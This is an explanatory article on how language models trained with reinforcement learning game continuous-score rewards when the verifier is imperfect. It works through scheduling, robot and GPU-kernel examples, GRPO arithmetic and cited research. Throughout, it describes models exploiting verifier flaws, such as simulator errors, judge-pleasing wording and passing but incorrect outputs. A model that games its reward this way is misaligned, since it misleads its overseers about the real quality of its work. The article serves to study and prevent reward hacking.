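# How continuous-score rewards are gamed when the verifier is imperfect

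## What are continuous-score rewards, and when does a model game one?

In reinforcement learning, an AI model attempts a task, a program or another model gives each attempt a numerical reward, and the training software adjusts the model to make attempts like the highly rewarded ones more likely. For school arithmetic, a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one is enough. But much useful work varies by degree, as when one program runs faster than another or one medical answer is more complete than another. For such work, developers use a continuous score, a reward that can take many values on a scale. Whatever computes the score makes mistakes, and a model can earn a high score in a way that does not serve the designer's purpose. This is called specification gaming, or reward hacking.

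### A schedule and its score

Suppose an operator has several thousand computing jobs and a cluster of machines, and wants all the jobs finished early. A schedule assigns each job to a machine and puts each machine's jobs in order. A program can easily check that a schedule is feasible by confirming that every job appears once and that no machine has more to run at one time than it can hold. But proving that no better schedule exists is intractable at the size of a production cluster, as He, Mang and colleagues (2026) point out in *FrontierSmith*, which presents a system that writes coding problems of this sort for training. Such a task is open-ended, meaning that there is no practical way to certify the best answer and several different approaches compete on quality.

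So the operator scores schedules by degree. One recipe in *FrontierSmith* compares each submission with a baseline, which can be as crude as a random valid schedule. For a quantity that should be small, such as finishing time, the recipe comes to

$$\text{score} = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{T}{T_0}\right)$$

where $T_0$ is the baseline's finishing time and $T$ the submission's. With a 100-minute baseline, an 80-minute schedule scores 0.20 and a 70-minute schedule 0.30. A schedule slower than the baseline gets 0, and so does a program that crashes. No schedule reaches 1, since it would have to finish in no time at all, so a score of 0.30 leaves open how much better anyone could do.

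The verifier is the program or model that examines an output and computes this number, its reward. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Barbarians at the Gate*, had language models write algorithms for computer systems and scored each version by running it, usually in a simulator, on a fixed set of workloads. On one problem, scheduling jobs on cheap interruptible machines across several cloud regions, the search produced an algorithm with roughly 30% greater savings than an expert's. The verifier can also be a language model, as in the training that Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. There, the verifier uses a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for a medical or scientific answer, and marks each criterion as met or unmet. The reward is the weighted share of marks in the answer's favour, so it is a continuous score between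 0 and 1 even though each mark is pass/fail.

The operator cares about an output's intended value, which is how well the output serves the designer's purpose, measured on the same scale as the score. The score error is the gap between the score and the intended value.

$$\text{score} = \text{intended value} + \text{score error}$$

Suppose a schedule finishes in 70 simulated minutes and scores 0.30, but an operator who knew everything about it would rate it no higher than an ordinary 95-minute schedule, which is worth 0.05. The score error is 0.30 − 0.05 = +0.25. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), subtracts in the opposite order, so its "proxy gap" is negative where the score error is positive. Researchers can't measure the intended value directly, or they would train on it. Instead, they check a training reward against an oracle reward,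 a more trustworthy measure that usually takes too much computation to use at every step. Mahmoud and colleagues, for instance, used a panel of three leading models as judges for evaluation only.

A pass/fail verifier can err only by accepting a bad output (a false positive) or rejecting a good one (a false negative). A continuous score can be wrong by any amount, and it can be slightly wrong about every output. Most controlled experiments on verifier error have used pass/fail rewards, so applying their results to continuous scores needs justification.

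### How a score changes what a model produces

A language model generates text with some randomness, so for any prompt it has a distribution over possible outputs. In reinforcement learning that distribution is the policy, and training shifts probability within it. A widely used method for doing so, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each prompt the policy produces a group of outputs (64 in that work, eight in He and colleagues' runs) and the verifier scores them all. The advantage of output $i$ is then

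$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of its own group. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, and the size of the advantage sets the strength of the push.

If four schedules score 0.10, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.30, the mean is 0.20 and the standard deviation is about 0.07, so the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. If the fourth is the schedule whose intended value is only 0.05, and the other scores are accurate, the update pushes the policy towards the worst of the four. An accurate score would have given that schedule an advantage of about −1.35.

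The formula depends only on how rewards differ within the group. Hou (2026) notes in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* that adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, doesn't change the advantages. A verifier that overrates every schedule by exactly 0.1 therefore does no damage. But scores that differ only in the third decimal place produce advantages just as large as widely spread scores do, so a tiny scoring error can decide which way the update goes. When the reward arrives only at the end, GRPO also gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in an output the same advantage, so a clever scheduling idea and a line of code in the same output that exploits a flaw in the simulator become more likely together.

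A score can affect results without any training. In best-of-n selection, a model generates n outputs and a program keeps the one that the verifier scores highest. Hou tried this with pass/fail verifiers on 512 grade-school mathematics problems, using 32 answers to each from a small model. A single answer was right 20.9% of the time. Selection with a perfect verifier reached 77.2%, the maximum possible because none of the 32 answers to the remaining problems was right. When Hou reversed the verifier's verdict at random in 10% of cases, accuracy fell to 53.1%. The drop is unsurprising because, on a hard problem where one answer in 32 is right, a 10% error rate produces about three false positives that compete with it.

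Evolutionary search repeats the selection over many rounds. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, keeps a population of programs. In each round, a language model writes variations on the better-scoring programs, an evaluator scores the variations, and the best become the parents of the next round. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaEvolve's use on 67 mathematical problems.

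### Why developers choose a scale

A pass/fail reward gives no direction when every attempt fails, though it looks safer than a continuous score, which can be wrong in many ways. If all the rewards in a GRPO group are equal, their standard deviation is zero and the advantage formula is undefined. Standard implementations then set every advantage to zero, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains, so the group contributes no reward signal. With instructions alone, Hou's small model answered 0.08% of the test questions correctly. At that rate, 99.4% of groups of eight would contain no right answer, and only about 40 of the 6,400 groups in a 200-step training run would provide a reward signal. Hou avoided this problem without a continuous score by putting three worked examples in the prompt, which raised the success rate to 18.3%. This remedy requires a model that can already succeed occasionally.

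*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi et al., 2026) compared pass/fail and partial-credit rewards on one problem from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Another language model assigned the partial credit by checking for five key steps of the solution. The model being trained solved the problem 3.9% of the time before training, about 10% after training with the pass/fail reward, and 92% after training with partial credit.

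This is strong evidence that graded feedback can lead a model to do something it almost never did before, though it comes from a single problem with a known answer and a reward the researchers built for that problem. In the same experiments, one version of the model, which the researchers had first trained away from the correct answer, reached an average reward of about 0.6 under partial credit but never solved the problem. In a simpler task, reproducing a film quotation exactly, a model that already knew the quotation did worse with a reward for closeness than with a pass/fail reward. Clay and colleagues think this probably happened because the closeness score gave the exact text too little advantage over a near miss.

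For open-ended work, the case for continuous rewards holds regardless of learning speed. Without a certified best answer, a pass/fail reward can show only whether a schedule is feasible or beats a threshold someone picked, and all schedules above the threshold get the same reward. *FrontierCS* (2025) is a benchmark of 156 computer-science problems of this kind. In one, the solver packs irregular shapes as tightly as possible. People and language models both produce valid packings that fall short of the optimum and differ a lot in density.

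A small change can turn an ordinary problem into one like these. In an example from He and colleagues, the task is to connect all the points of a network with the lowest total weight, which a simple greedy method solves exactly. If the number of connections at each point is limited, finding an exact solution becomes infeasible for large networks, so approximate solutions are judged by their quality. Training on problems altered in this way improved results on open-ended benchmarks more than training on pass/fail problems did. Continuous scores also help search. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve excels when it can improve a smooth score step by step, and sometimes struggles when it can't.

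### When a high score counts as gaming

An exploit is a way of producing outputs that the verifier scores too high. Some exploits work because the verifier measures the stated goal wrongly. The operator's stated goal is to finish early. If a simulator leaves out the time for copying data between machines, it might report 70 minutes for a schedule that scatters related jobs across the cluster, when the real cluster would need 82. Cheng and colleagues, who are optimistic about verifiers in this field, concede that it is far from trivial to build simulators that are faithful and take little compute.

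In other cases the verifier measures the stated goal correctly, but somebody stated the goal badly. Our operator asked for the batch to finish early and forgot to mention that some jobs are urgent. A schedule that runs the urgent jobs last can finish very early and still be nearly useless. Hou's experiment included a simple example of the same fault, a verifier that checked only whether an answer had the required layout. It judged layout well enough, but only 21.3% of the answers selected with it were right, about the same as picking at random.

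Both faults can raise the score of a single output. The schedule that scored 0.30 would have scored 0.18 with an accurate finishing time, and its intended value was 0.05. The simulator's error therefore added 0.12 to the score, and the badly stated goal added 0.13, which would remain even with a perfect simulator.

Mahmoud and colleagues separated the two faults in real training runs. They looked for wrong measurements by comparing the training verifier with their panel of stronger judges on the same rubrics, and for what the rubrics had left out by comparing judges who used a rubric with judges who didn't. A stronger training verifier greatly reduced the wrong measurements but did not fix the rubric's omissions. Judges with the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without it preferred the answers of the model before training. Training had made the answers more complete,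 but also less factually correct and less concise.

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind, 2020) described behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one example, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, but it flipped the red block over instead because its reward was the height of that block's underside. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition, under which a training reward is hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order to the true reward.

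That standard is demanding because one wrongly ordered pair of policies is enough to fail it, even if training never moves between the two. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a test under which a policy is reward hacking when optimising the training reward leaves it with less true reward than a base policy, such as typical human driving in a traffic simulation. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this test as less strict. Its result depends on the base policy. A scheduling policy with an average intended value of 0.05 is hacking if the base policy averaged 0.10, but not if the base policy averaged 0.02, even if its scores are inflated by the same amount in both cases. The broader definition, a high score that does not serve the designer's purpose, covers both cases but requires a judgement about what that purpose was.

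Training can fail without any gaming. A degenerate strategy is an approach, honest or not, that wins so reliably that the task no longer rewards any other. If placing the longest jobs first beats everything else on the test workloads, a model that always does so has earned its score, but it no longer learns anything about scheduling from the task. Some score errors also can't be exploited. Random jitter in a simulator's clock is one example, because no feature of a schedule causes it. The missing copying time is exploitable because the policy can learn to trigger the error by scattering related jobs.

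## Why does optimising a score find the verifier's mistakes?

A policy can't learn to exploit random jitter in a simulator's clock, but the jitter still affects selection. If a program keeps the highest-scoring of 100 schedules, the winner is usually a good schedule with a lucky measurement, and comparing more schedules increases the average error in the winner's favour. Errors that depend on the output's properties can do far more damage.

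### Good outputs and lucky ones

Suppose a model's outputs vary in intended value and the verifier adds an error to each. Let value and error both follow the normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean zero, independently of each other, on a scale without limits. The variance of the score is then the sum of the two variances. If $m_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ independent standard normal variables, the winner of best-of-n selection has an expected score of

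$$m_n\sqrt{\text{var(value)}+\text{var(error)}}$$

Only part of that score is value. As Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show, outputs with a given score have an average value equal to the score times var(value)/(var(value) + var(error)). Multiplying the two expressions gives the real gain from selection:

$$\text{expected gain} = m_n\,\frac{\text{var(value)}}{\sqrt{\text{var(value)}+\text{var(error)}}}$$

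The expected ranges in John D. Cook's *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) are twice $m_n$, so $m_{100}$ is about 2.51. If true quality and verifier error both have variance 1, the highest-scoring of 100 outputs scores 3.55 on average, of which 1.77 is true quality and the other half is verifier error.

With a perfect verifier, the selected output would have been worth 2.51, so the errors reduce its value by about 0.73. Selection still helps. Best-of-10 gains 1.09, and the gain keeps growing with $n$ because $m_n$ keeps growing, though slowly. Even with an error variance of 4, best-of-100 gains 1.12.

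If this were the only kind of error, more optimisation would never make the results worse. Gao and colleagues found that it did. They used a reward model (a model trained to score answers as people would) with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement, and trained smaller reward models on its preferences. When they optimised against a smaller model's scores, the large model's score first rose and then fell. This happened both with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n, which they tested with up to 60,000 answers. They concluded that the errors could not all be independent noise of this kind.

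### When one output in a hundred is an exploit

Now let 1% of the outputs use an exploit that scores 10 and is worth −1, while the other 99% behave as before. A score of 10 is about seven standard deviations above the ordinary average, so an exploit wins practically every time one appears. The chance that at least one appears is $1-0.99^n$, which is 9.6% for 10 outputs and 63% for 100. The winner's average value is

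$$0.99^n\,\frac{m_n}{\sqrt2}-(1-0.99^n)$$

| Outputs (n) | Chance of an exploit | Winner's average score | Winner's average value | Average value without the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.10 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 2.92 | 0.89 | 1.09 |
| 15 | 14.0% | 3.51 | 0.92 | 1.23 |
| 50 | 39.5% | 5.87 | 0.57 | 1.59 |
| 100 | 63.4% | 7.64 | 0.02 | 1.77 |
| 200 | 86.6% | 9.18 | −0.61 | 1.94 |

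The value peaks at around 15 outputs. By 100, nearly all the benefit is gone, and by 200, picking an output at random would be much better. The score keeps rising throughout, so an operator watching only the score would not notice the decline.

The damage comes from errors on a few bad outputs, which are then selected, rather than from the total amount of error. Ordinary errors and exploits together have a variance of about 2.2, and independent normal errors with that variance would have left best-of-100 with a gain of 1.40.

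*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes four possible curves: a rise followed by a fall, steady improvement, immediate decline, and a decline followed by a recovery. Which one occurs depends on how value changes towards the top of the score range. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that best-of-n depends mainly on the top $1/n$ of the scores, so a fault confined to the top 1% barely shows until $n$ approaches 100. Excellent results with ten outputs can therefore reveal little about what will happen with 200.

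Average accuracy can hide such a fault too. In the example, the verifier ranks a random pair of ordinary outputs correctly 75% of the time, and adding the exploits lowers this only to about 74%. Gui and colleagues tested 13 real reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 answers to each prompt. In six of the 65 combinations, all of which involved writing code, the highest-scoring eighth of the answers was worse than average. With one of those reward models, the selected programs were correct 17 percentage points less often than randomly picked ones. But real faults may be easier to notice than the one in the example, since plain ranking accuracy was about as good as a statistic designed for the top scores at predicting where limiting $n$ would help.

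### Very large errors and the penalty for straying

In training, developers often try to contain reward errors by penalising the policy for straying from the starting model. The usual measure of straying is the KL divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

where $P$ is the new distribution over outputs and $Q$ the old one. It is zero if nothing has changed. For scale, best-of-100 has a KL divergence of at most 3.6 from the model it samples.

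Whether this penalty works depends on how common enormous errors are. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-tx}$ as $x$ grows. Financial returns are a familiar example, while the normal distribution is light-tailed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers a starting model whose rewards are heavy-tailed with a finite mean and depend only on the finished text. It proves that for any target average reward, however high, and any KL limit, however tight, some policy reaches the target within the limit. If the intended value is light-tailed, so that the heavy tail comes from the errors, there are policies whose reward grows without bound while their value ends up no better than the starting model's.

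The proof works by making very high-reward outputs slightly more common. Suppose the chance of a reward above $x$ is $1/x^3$, for $x$ of at least 1. Rewards above 1,000 then occur once in a billion outputs and average 1,500. A policy that produces them 1% of the time raises its average reward by about 15, with a KL divergence of only 0.15. A policy that produces rewards above a million once in 100,000 outputs also gains about 15, with a KL divergence of 0.0003. The same gain therefore requires a smaller change to the policy when the errors are more extreme.

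With light tails, this trick requires too much KL divergence. If rewards followed a standard normal distribution, getting one above 1,000 even 1% of the time would take a KL divergence of about 5,000. The ideal policy under a KL penalty multiplies each output's original probability by $e^{\text{reward}/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. When reward is value plus an independent error, the multiplier splits into one factor for value and another for error, so high-value outputs get the same boost as they would from a perfect verifier. Kwa and colleagues proved that if value and error are both light-tailed and value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the average value without limit.

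The independence assumption matters, as a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues shows. In it, value is normal with variance 1. The verifier measures very good and very bad outputs perfectly, but adds a normal error with variance 4 to mediocre ones, those worth between −1 and 1. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of value, yet however high a score we require, the average value of the outputs that reach it never rises above 1, the maximum for a mediocre output. Without error, a score of 10 requires an output ten standard deviations better than average, while a mediocre output needs an error of only about five standard deviations. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit of the average value as 0, but the better mediocre outputs need smaller errors to reach a high score, which raises the limit to 1.) Errors in real verifiers are probably not independent of value either, and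 Kwa and colleagues think this explains the decline that Gao and colleagues saw.

The heavy-tail theorem proves that bad policies exist within the KL limit, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues also examined two open reward models, whose scores looked mostly light-tailed. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, therefore created heavy tails by raising a reward model's scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping their signs. They trained a small language model on these scores using GRPO and a KL penalty. As the policy moved away from the starting model, its score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. A different penalty, which penalises the policy more heavily for making any single output many times likelier, gave much steadier results. Raising the scores to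 a power this way doesn't change their order, so it would not have affected best-of-n.

### What a limited scale changes

A schedule's score of $1-T/T_0$ can't exceed 1, and limits like this prevent the enormous errors behind the catastrophe in the theorem. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) shows that if all score errors lie in a range of width $M$, a policy at KL divergence $d$ from the starting model has an average score error at most $M\sqrt{d/2}$ above the starting model's. If score and value both run from 0 to 1, $M$ is at most 2, so a KL divergence of 0.02 can add no more than 0.2 to the average error. For best-of-100, however, the KL divergence is 3.6 and the formula allows an increase of 2.7, which rules nothing out because the increase can't exceed 2 anyway.

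A limited scale also doesn't stop an ordinary exploit from winning. Selection uses only the order of the scores, so any increasing function that squeezed the scores in the table's example into the range from 0 to 1 would leave the same winner every time. Limits also cause a problem when the intended value itself has extremes. Kwa and colleagues point out that a trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to seek huge gains or avoid huge losses.

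### Exploits that tie and exploits that win

A pass/fail reward also changes the order, because it ranks all passing outputs equally, so an exploit can at best tie with an honest success. Suppose the verifier in the earlier example passes every output that scores above 2. About 8% of ordinary outputs pass, along with all the exploits, so exploits make up about 11% of the passes. Selection then picks a passing output at random. With 100 outputs to choose from, the winner is worth 1.06 on average, compared with 0.02 under the continuous score, and a larger $n$ doesn't lower that figure. However, the pass/fail rule loses some precision. Without any exploits, it would gain 1.32, while the continuous score would gain 1.77.

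*Learn from What We HAVE* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) derives a general formula for pass/fail selection when the verifier is equally accurate on good and bad outputs. Any accuracy above 50% helps. If 90% of a robot's proposed actions are good and the verifier is right 90% of the time, choosing between just two proposals raises the success rate to 97%. Generating more proposals raises the rate further, without ever lowering it, up to a ceiling of about 99%, which is the share of passing actions that are good.

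Under a continuous score, one exploit can outscore every honest solution. If an honest schedule is in the same training group as such an exploit, it can score below the group's average, and the update then makes that schedule less likely. The policy can also learn an exploit step by step if, for example, scattering some related jobs across the cluster raises the simulator's score a little and scattering more raises it further. Continuous rewards are attractive because they reward gradual improvement, but *What Broke & Why* (2026) warns that a model can gradually raise its score without getting any better at the task.

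But an exploit doesn't always get the highest score. The simulator that ignored copying time raised one schedule's score from 0.18 to 0.30, but a schedule that scored 0.35 without exploiting the error would still beat it. Training can still go wrong when an exploit only ties with a correct answer. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports a GRPO experiment in which the share of answers that passed rose from 69.5% to 99.4% while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%.

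### Weights, selection and prompts

Developers can optimise against a score by training a model's weights, by selecting among its outputs, or by revising the prompt. Wahi compares the dangers of these three methods. Selection can return only what the model already produces, so best-of-100 is very unlikely to return an exploit that appears once in a million outputs. Training can make such an exploit common, and the change lasts. A prompt is easy to read, but a short edit can alter the answers to every later question in ways that are hard to foresee.

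Wahi calculated what each method would do with five possible outputs to show how much the results depend on the verifier's particular fault. The outputs had an average value of 0.31. One faulty verifier overrated two rare outputs, which made up 4% of the total.

- Best-of-n raised the average value to 0.68 at $n=8$, then drove it down towards 0.10.
- A mathematical stand-in for training reached 0.67 and fell to 0.40 at the strongest setting.
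- A stand-in for prompt revision, which could shift the outputs only to a limited extent, finished at 0.60.

Another faulty verifier overrated the most common output, which was worthless. Training and selection then made results worse from the start, and prompt revision ended with a score of 0.87 but a value of 0.04. The limited method was fairly safe when the exploit was rare but gave no protection when it was common. Wahi concludes that no method is always the safest. The example supports that conclusion, but it doesn't show how often each failure happens, because the stand-ins are much simpler than real training or prompting.

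Wahi gives some evidence from a production system, where automatically revising the prompt raised the pass rate for the model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used vocabulary that the judge scored highly, but the model was no more precise at identifying defects. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting model in KL divergence than best-of-n did for a similar effect. The two methods looked more alike when compared at equal training scores, though reinforcement learning's peak score from the large model was somewhat higher. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare risk between methods.

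### Robots that choose among movements

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) tested selection with errors the researchers had put into the verifier. A model controlled a simulated robot arm using images and written instructions, and proposed between 1 and 75 short movements at each decision. The verifier predicted the result of each movement in its own simulator and gave it a continuous score, half for safety and half for progress. The robot then carried out the highest-scoring movement. The researchers ran 60 task cases ten times for each setting. They counted a run as a safe completion if the robot finished the task without breaking a rule, such as the one against touching a simulated human hand.

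They compared an accurate verifier with three faulty ones. One had random errors in the predicted positions of objects, typically 10 cm in each direction. The other two simulated an arm that responded too weakly or too strongly to commands.

| Verifier | Movements to choose from | Safe completions | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Accurate | 75 | 49.8% | 4.5% |
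| Position errors | 75 | 44.5% | 9.8% |
| Arm too weak | 75 | 48.7% | 7.8% |
| Arm too strong | 75 | 47.8% | 9.5% |

On average, the faulty verifiers wasted much of the possible benefit but did no net harm. With position errors, the winning movements had an average predicted score of 0.190 but averaged only 0.020 in the accurate simulator. Nearly all of the predicted score was error, much as the selection formula would suggest for a very noisy verifier.

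In some tasks, results did get worse with more candidates. In the hardest group of tasks near people, with the arm simulated as too strong, safe completions fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75. When the researchers increased the runs per case to 18, the fall was similar, from 77% to 64%. In a task where the robot hands over a soda can, position errors cut completions from 50% with five candidates to 10% with 75, though each figure rests on only ten runs. Khattar and colleagues picked out these cases after seeing the results, so the cases illustrate what can happen but are weak evidence of how often it does.

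A separate analysis by the same team shows more directly how selection finds the verifier's mistakes. Using saved decisions with position errors, the team discarded every movement that the verifier predicted to be unsafe and chose the best-scoring of the rest. This rule selected an unsafe movement 95 times with five candidates per decision, and 161 times with 75. The filter couldn't remove these movements because the verifier had wrongly predicted that they were safe.

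Learned scores can fail much more severely. In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) trained scorers on people's choices between pairs of robot clips, then had a planner search for movements that scored well. For a drawer-opening task, one author compared 300 pairs and agreed with the true ranking on 97.6% of those the author could decide. The robot opened the drawer in all 20 runs when the planner ignored the scores and averaged its proposals, but in none of 20 when it searched hard for high scores. In a best-of-n test with a scorer trained on 500 computer-labelled pairs, choosing the highest-scoring of 16 or more actions was worse than taking a single noisy one.

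Bakshi and Bose trace the failures to the scorer's errors on the movements the planner proposes. The scorer's accuracy on held-out comparisons does not predict these errors. If the errors across $n$ proposals have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the winning proposal's error can exceed the average by up to $\sigma\sqrt{n-1}$, which is almost $10\sigma$ for 100 proposals. It reaches this maximum when all the other proposals have the same error.

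## How does a single strategy take over training?

Training compares a model's outputs thousands of times and updates the model after each comparison, so an approach with a small early lead can become the only one the model uses.

### An honest winner, a safe answer or an exploit

Sometimes one legitimate method is the best, like the longest-jobs-first rule in the earlier scheduling example. The task is then not open-ended, and idea divergence (the probability that two independently generated solutions use different core strategies) falls towards zero even though every score is accurate.

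A safe answer can take over without being the best. This happens when an ambitious attempt usually fails and scores nothing, while an unambitious one reliably earns a decent score. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, ran into this when they trained a model to write CUDA kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. Each kernel had to reproduce the output of a reference program written in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. An incorrect kernel scored 0, and a correct one scored

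$$0.3+\frac{T_{\text{reference}}}{T_{\text{kernel}}}$$

where each $T$ is a running time, so matching the reference's speed was worth 1.3.

Suppose the model can either write a correct kernel at half the reference's speed, which always works, or attempt one at twice the speed. With a correctness bonus of 0.3 added to the speedup, the safe kernel scores 0.8, a successful fast one 2.3, and a failed one 0. The fast attempt therefore earns a higher average reward only if it works more than about 35% of the time. Raising the bonus to 1 raises this threshold to 50%, and removing the bonus lowers it to 25%. When Baronio and colleagues set the bonus to 1, the model concentrated on correct kernels and explored speed less, and its reward levelled off and then fell. The reward also levelled off with no bonus, so they kept a small one. When they tried rewarding kernels just for compiling or running,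 the model produced kernels that compiled but weren't necessarily correct.

Letting the model revise its work helped more. In the final version, the model had four turns at each kernel during training. Each turn's reward included part of the reward for later turns, so a failed early attempt could still earn something. The team tested the result on 100 new tasks, with 16 tries of eight turns each. The models trained with and without revision both produced a correct kernel on 82% of the tasks. The fastest kernels averaged 1.10 times the reference's speed after training with revision, and 0.85 times without it.

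An exploit takes over when it outscores honest work, as when schedules that scatter related jobs across the cluster beat all those that don't. An operator who watches only the score can't tell this from the other two cases, an honest winner and a safe answer, because in all three the score rises and the outputs grow more alike. The operator needs a new task if an honest strategy has won, a different balance of rewards if a safe answer has, and a better verifier if an exploit has.

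### Why a tiny lead pushes as hard as a huge one

GRPO helps small leads to grow, because it divides each output's distance from the group's mean by the group's standard deviation. Take eight schedules, of which seven score $a$ and one scores $a+d$. The mean is $a+d/8$, so the leader is $7d/8$ above it and the others are $d/8$ below. The standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{(7d/8)^2+7(d/8)^2}{8}}=\frac{\sqrt7\,d}{8}$$

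and the leader's advantage is therefore

$$\frac{7d/8}{\sqrt7\,d/8}=\sqrt7\approx 2.65$$

The margin $d$ cancels out, so it affects neither the leader's advantage nor those of the other seven schedules, which are about −0.38 each. Some software uses a slightly different standard deviation, which makes the leader's advantage 2.47. Most software also adds a small constant to the denominator, which matters only for extremely small margins. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that with groups of two, the advantages depend only on the sign of the difference between the rewards.

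Now suppose all eight schedules are honest and worth 0.20, and jitter in the simulator's clock moves their scores by up to 0.002.

| Scores of the eight schedules | Leader's advantage | Leader's distance from the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Seven at 0.20, one at 0.21 | 2.65 | 0.009 |
| Seven at 0.20, one at 0.90 | 2.65 | 0.61 |
| 0.198, 0.199, 0.199, 0.200, 0.200, 0.201, 0.201, 0.202 | 1.63 | 0.002 |

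There is nothing to learn from the group in the last row, but its advantages are still of ordinary size, because the squared advantages average exactly 1 in any group whose scores aren't all equal.

Pure noise in the score pushes the model's weights in no consistent direction. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) shows that if updates are independent and average zero, the weights wander, and their expected squared distance from the starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps. An exploit that reliably adds 0.01 to the score is more dangerous because it pushes the weights in the same direction every time.

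The division limits the push from a very successful exploit. Without it, the schedule at 0.90 would push 70 times as hard as the one at 0.21. But a big exploit can still shrink the differences in advantage between honest outputs. If eight honest schedules score 0.10, 0.30 and six times 0.20, the best has an advantage of 2. If an exploit scoring 0.90 replaces one of the schedules at 0.20, the best honest schedule's advantage drops to 0.05, and training hardly favours it.

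The same limit applies to penalties. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) proves that when the verifier catches one exploit in a group, no penalty can push that exploit's advantage below a fixed value, about −2.5 for a group of eight outputs. A large penalty also gives every other output in the group a small positive advantage, including any exploit the verifier missed.

### How a small lead becomes a monopoly

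Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked out the size of the update for pass/fail rewards. If $k$ of the $G$ outputs in a group pass, the update moves the policy from the failing outputs towards the passing ones with a strength of

$$\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

which is zero if all the outputs agree and greatest if they split evenly. The same formula applies to a continuous score when a group contains only two different values, since the division removes the gap between them.

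Suppose that honest schedules all tie and that 1% of the model's schedules use an exploit that scores 0.01 more. Only 7.7% of groups of eight contain an exploit, and the other groups have no effect on training because their scores tie. But each group that contains one makes exploits more common. When their share reaches 10%, they appear in 57% of groups. At 99%, only 7.7% of groups contain an honest schedule, and a lone honest schedule among seven exploits has an advantage of −2.65. If the share reaches 100%, every group ties and the reward can't move the policy back toward honest schedules.

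In practice, honest scores vary, which slows this down. If their standard deviation is 0.05, a rare exploit with a lead of 0.01 has an average advantage of only about 0.2. As training makes the honest schedules more alike, that advantage grows, so an exploit that did little harm early on can take over later.

Pass/fail rewards behave differently from continuous ones once the outputs converge. *PAPO* (2026) reports a pass/fail run in which the share of outputs with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69% as more groups became all right or all wrong. Learning slowed because fewer outputs carried a training signal. A continuous score with measurement noise rarely produces exact ties, so a policy that has settled on one honest method keeps getting full-sized updates, driven by noise or by whatever small exploit is available.

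Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, shows that a small bonus can redirect training. Wang trained language-model agents on household tasks in a text-based simulation, with a reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure. The agents also received a bonus, totaling at most 0.1 per attempt, for getting better at predicting what they would observe next. When every attempt in a group failed, most of the difference in reward between them came from the bonus, and the division enlarged that difference to full size. The agents learned to predict their observations almost perfectly but completed almost no tasks.

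Reducing the bonus to a tenth of its size didn't help, and the final success rate was 1% or less at all three sizes Wang tried. When Wang removed only the division, success returned to the level of training without the bonus, which is strong evidence that the division caused the collapse. Leaving out the groups in which every attempt failed only partly fixed the problem. The bonus also caused failures in a simulated shopping task with a continuous score for each purchase, so the problem isn't limited to pass/fail tasks.

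### What changes without the division

In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the problem comes down to the share of a group's variance that is noise:

$$\frac{\text{var(noise)}}{\text{var(value)}+\text{var(noise)}}$$

If the verifier's noise has a standard deviation of 0.02, it accounts for half of the score variance in a group of outputs whose real differences also have a standard deviation of 0.02. In a group whose real differences have a standard deviation of 0.20, it accounts for about 1%. Dividing by each group's standard deviation gives both groups equal weight in training, although the first would otherwise count for much less.

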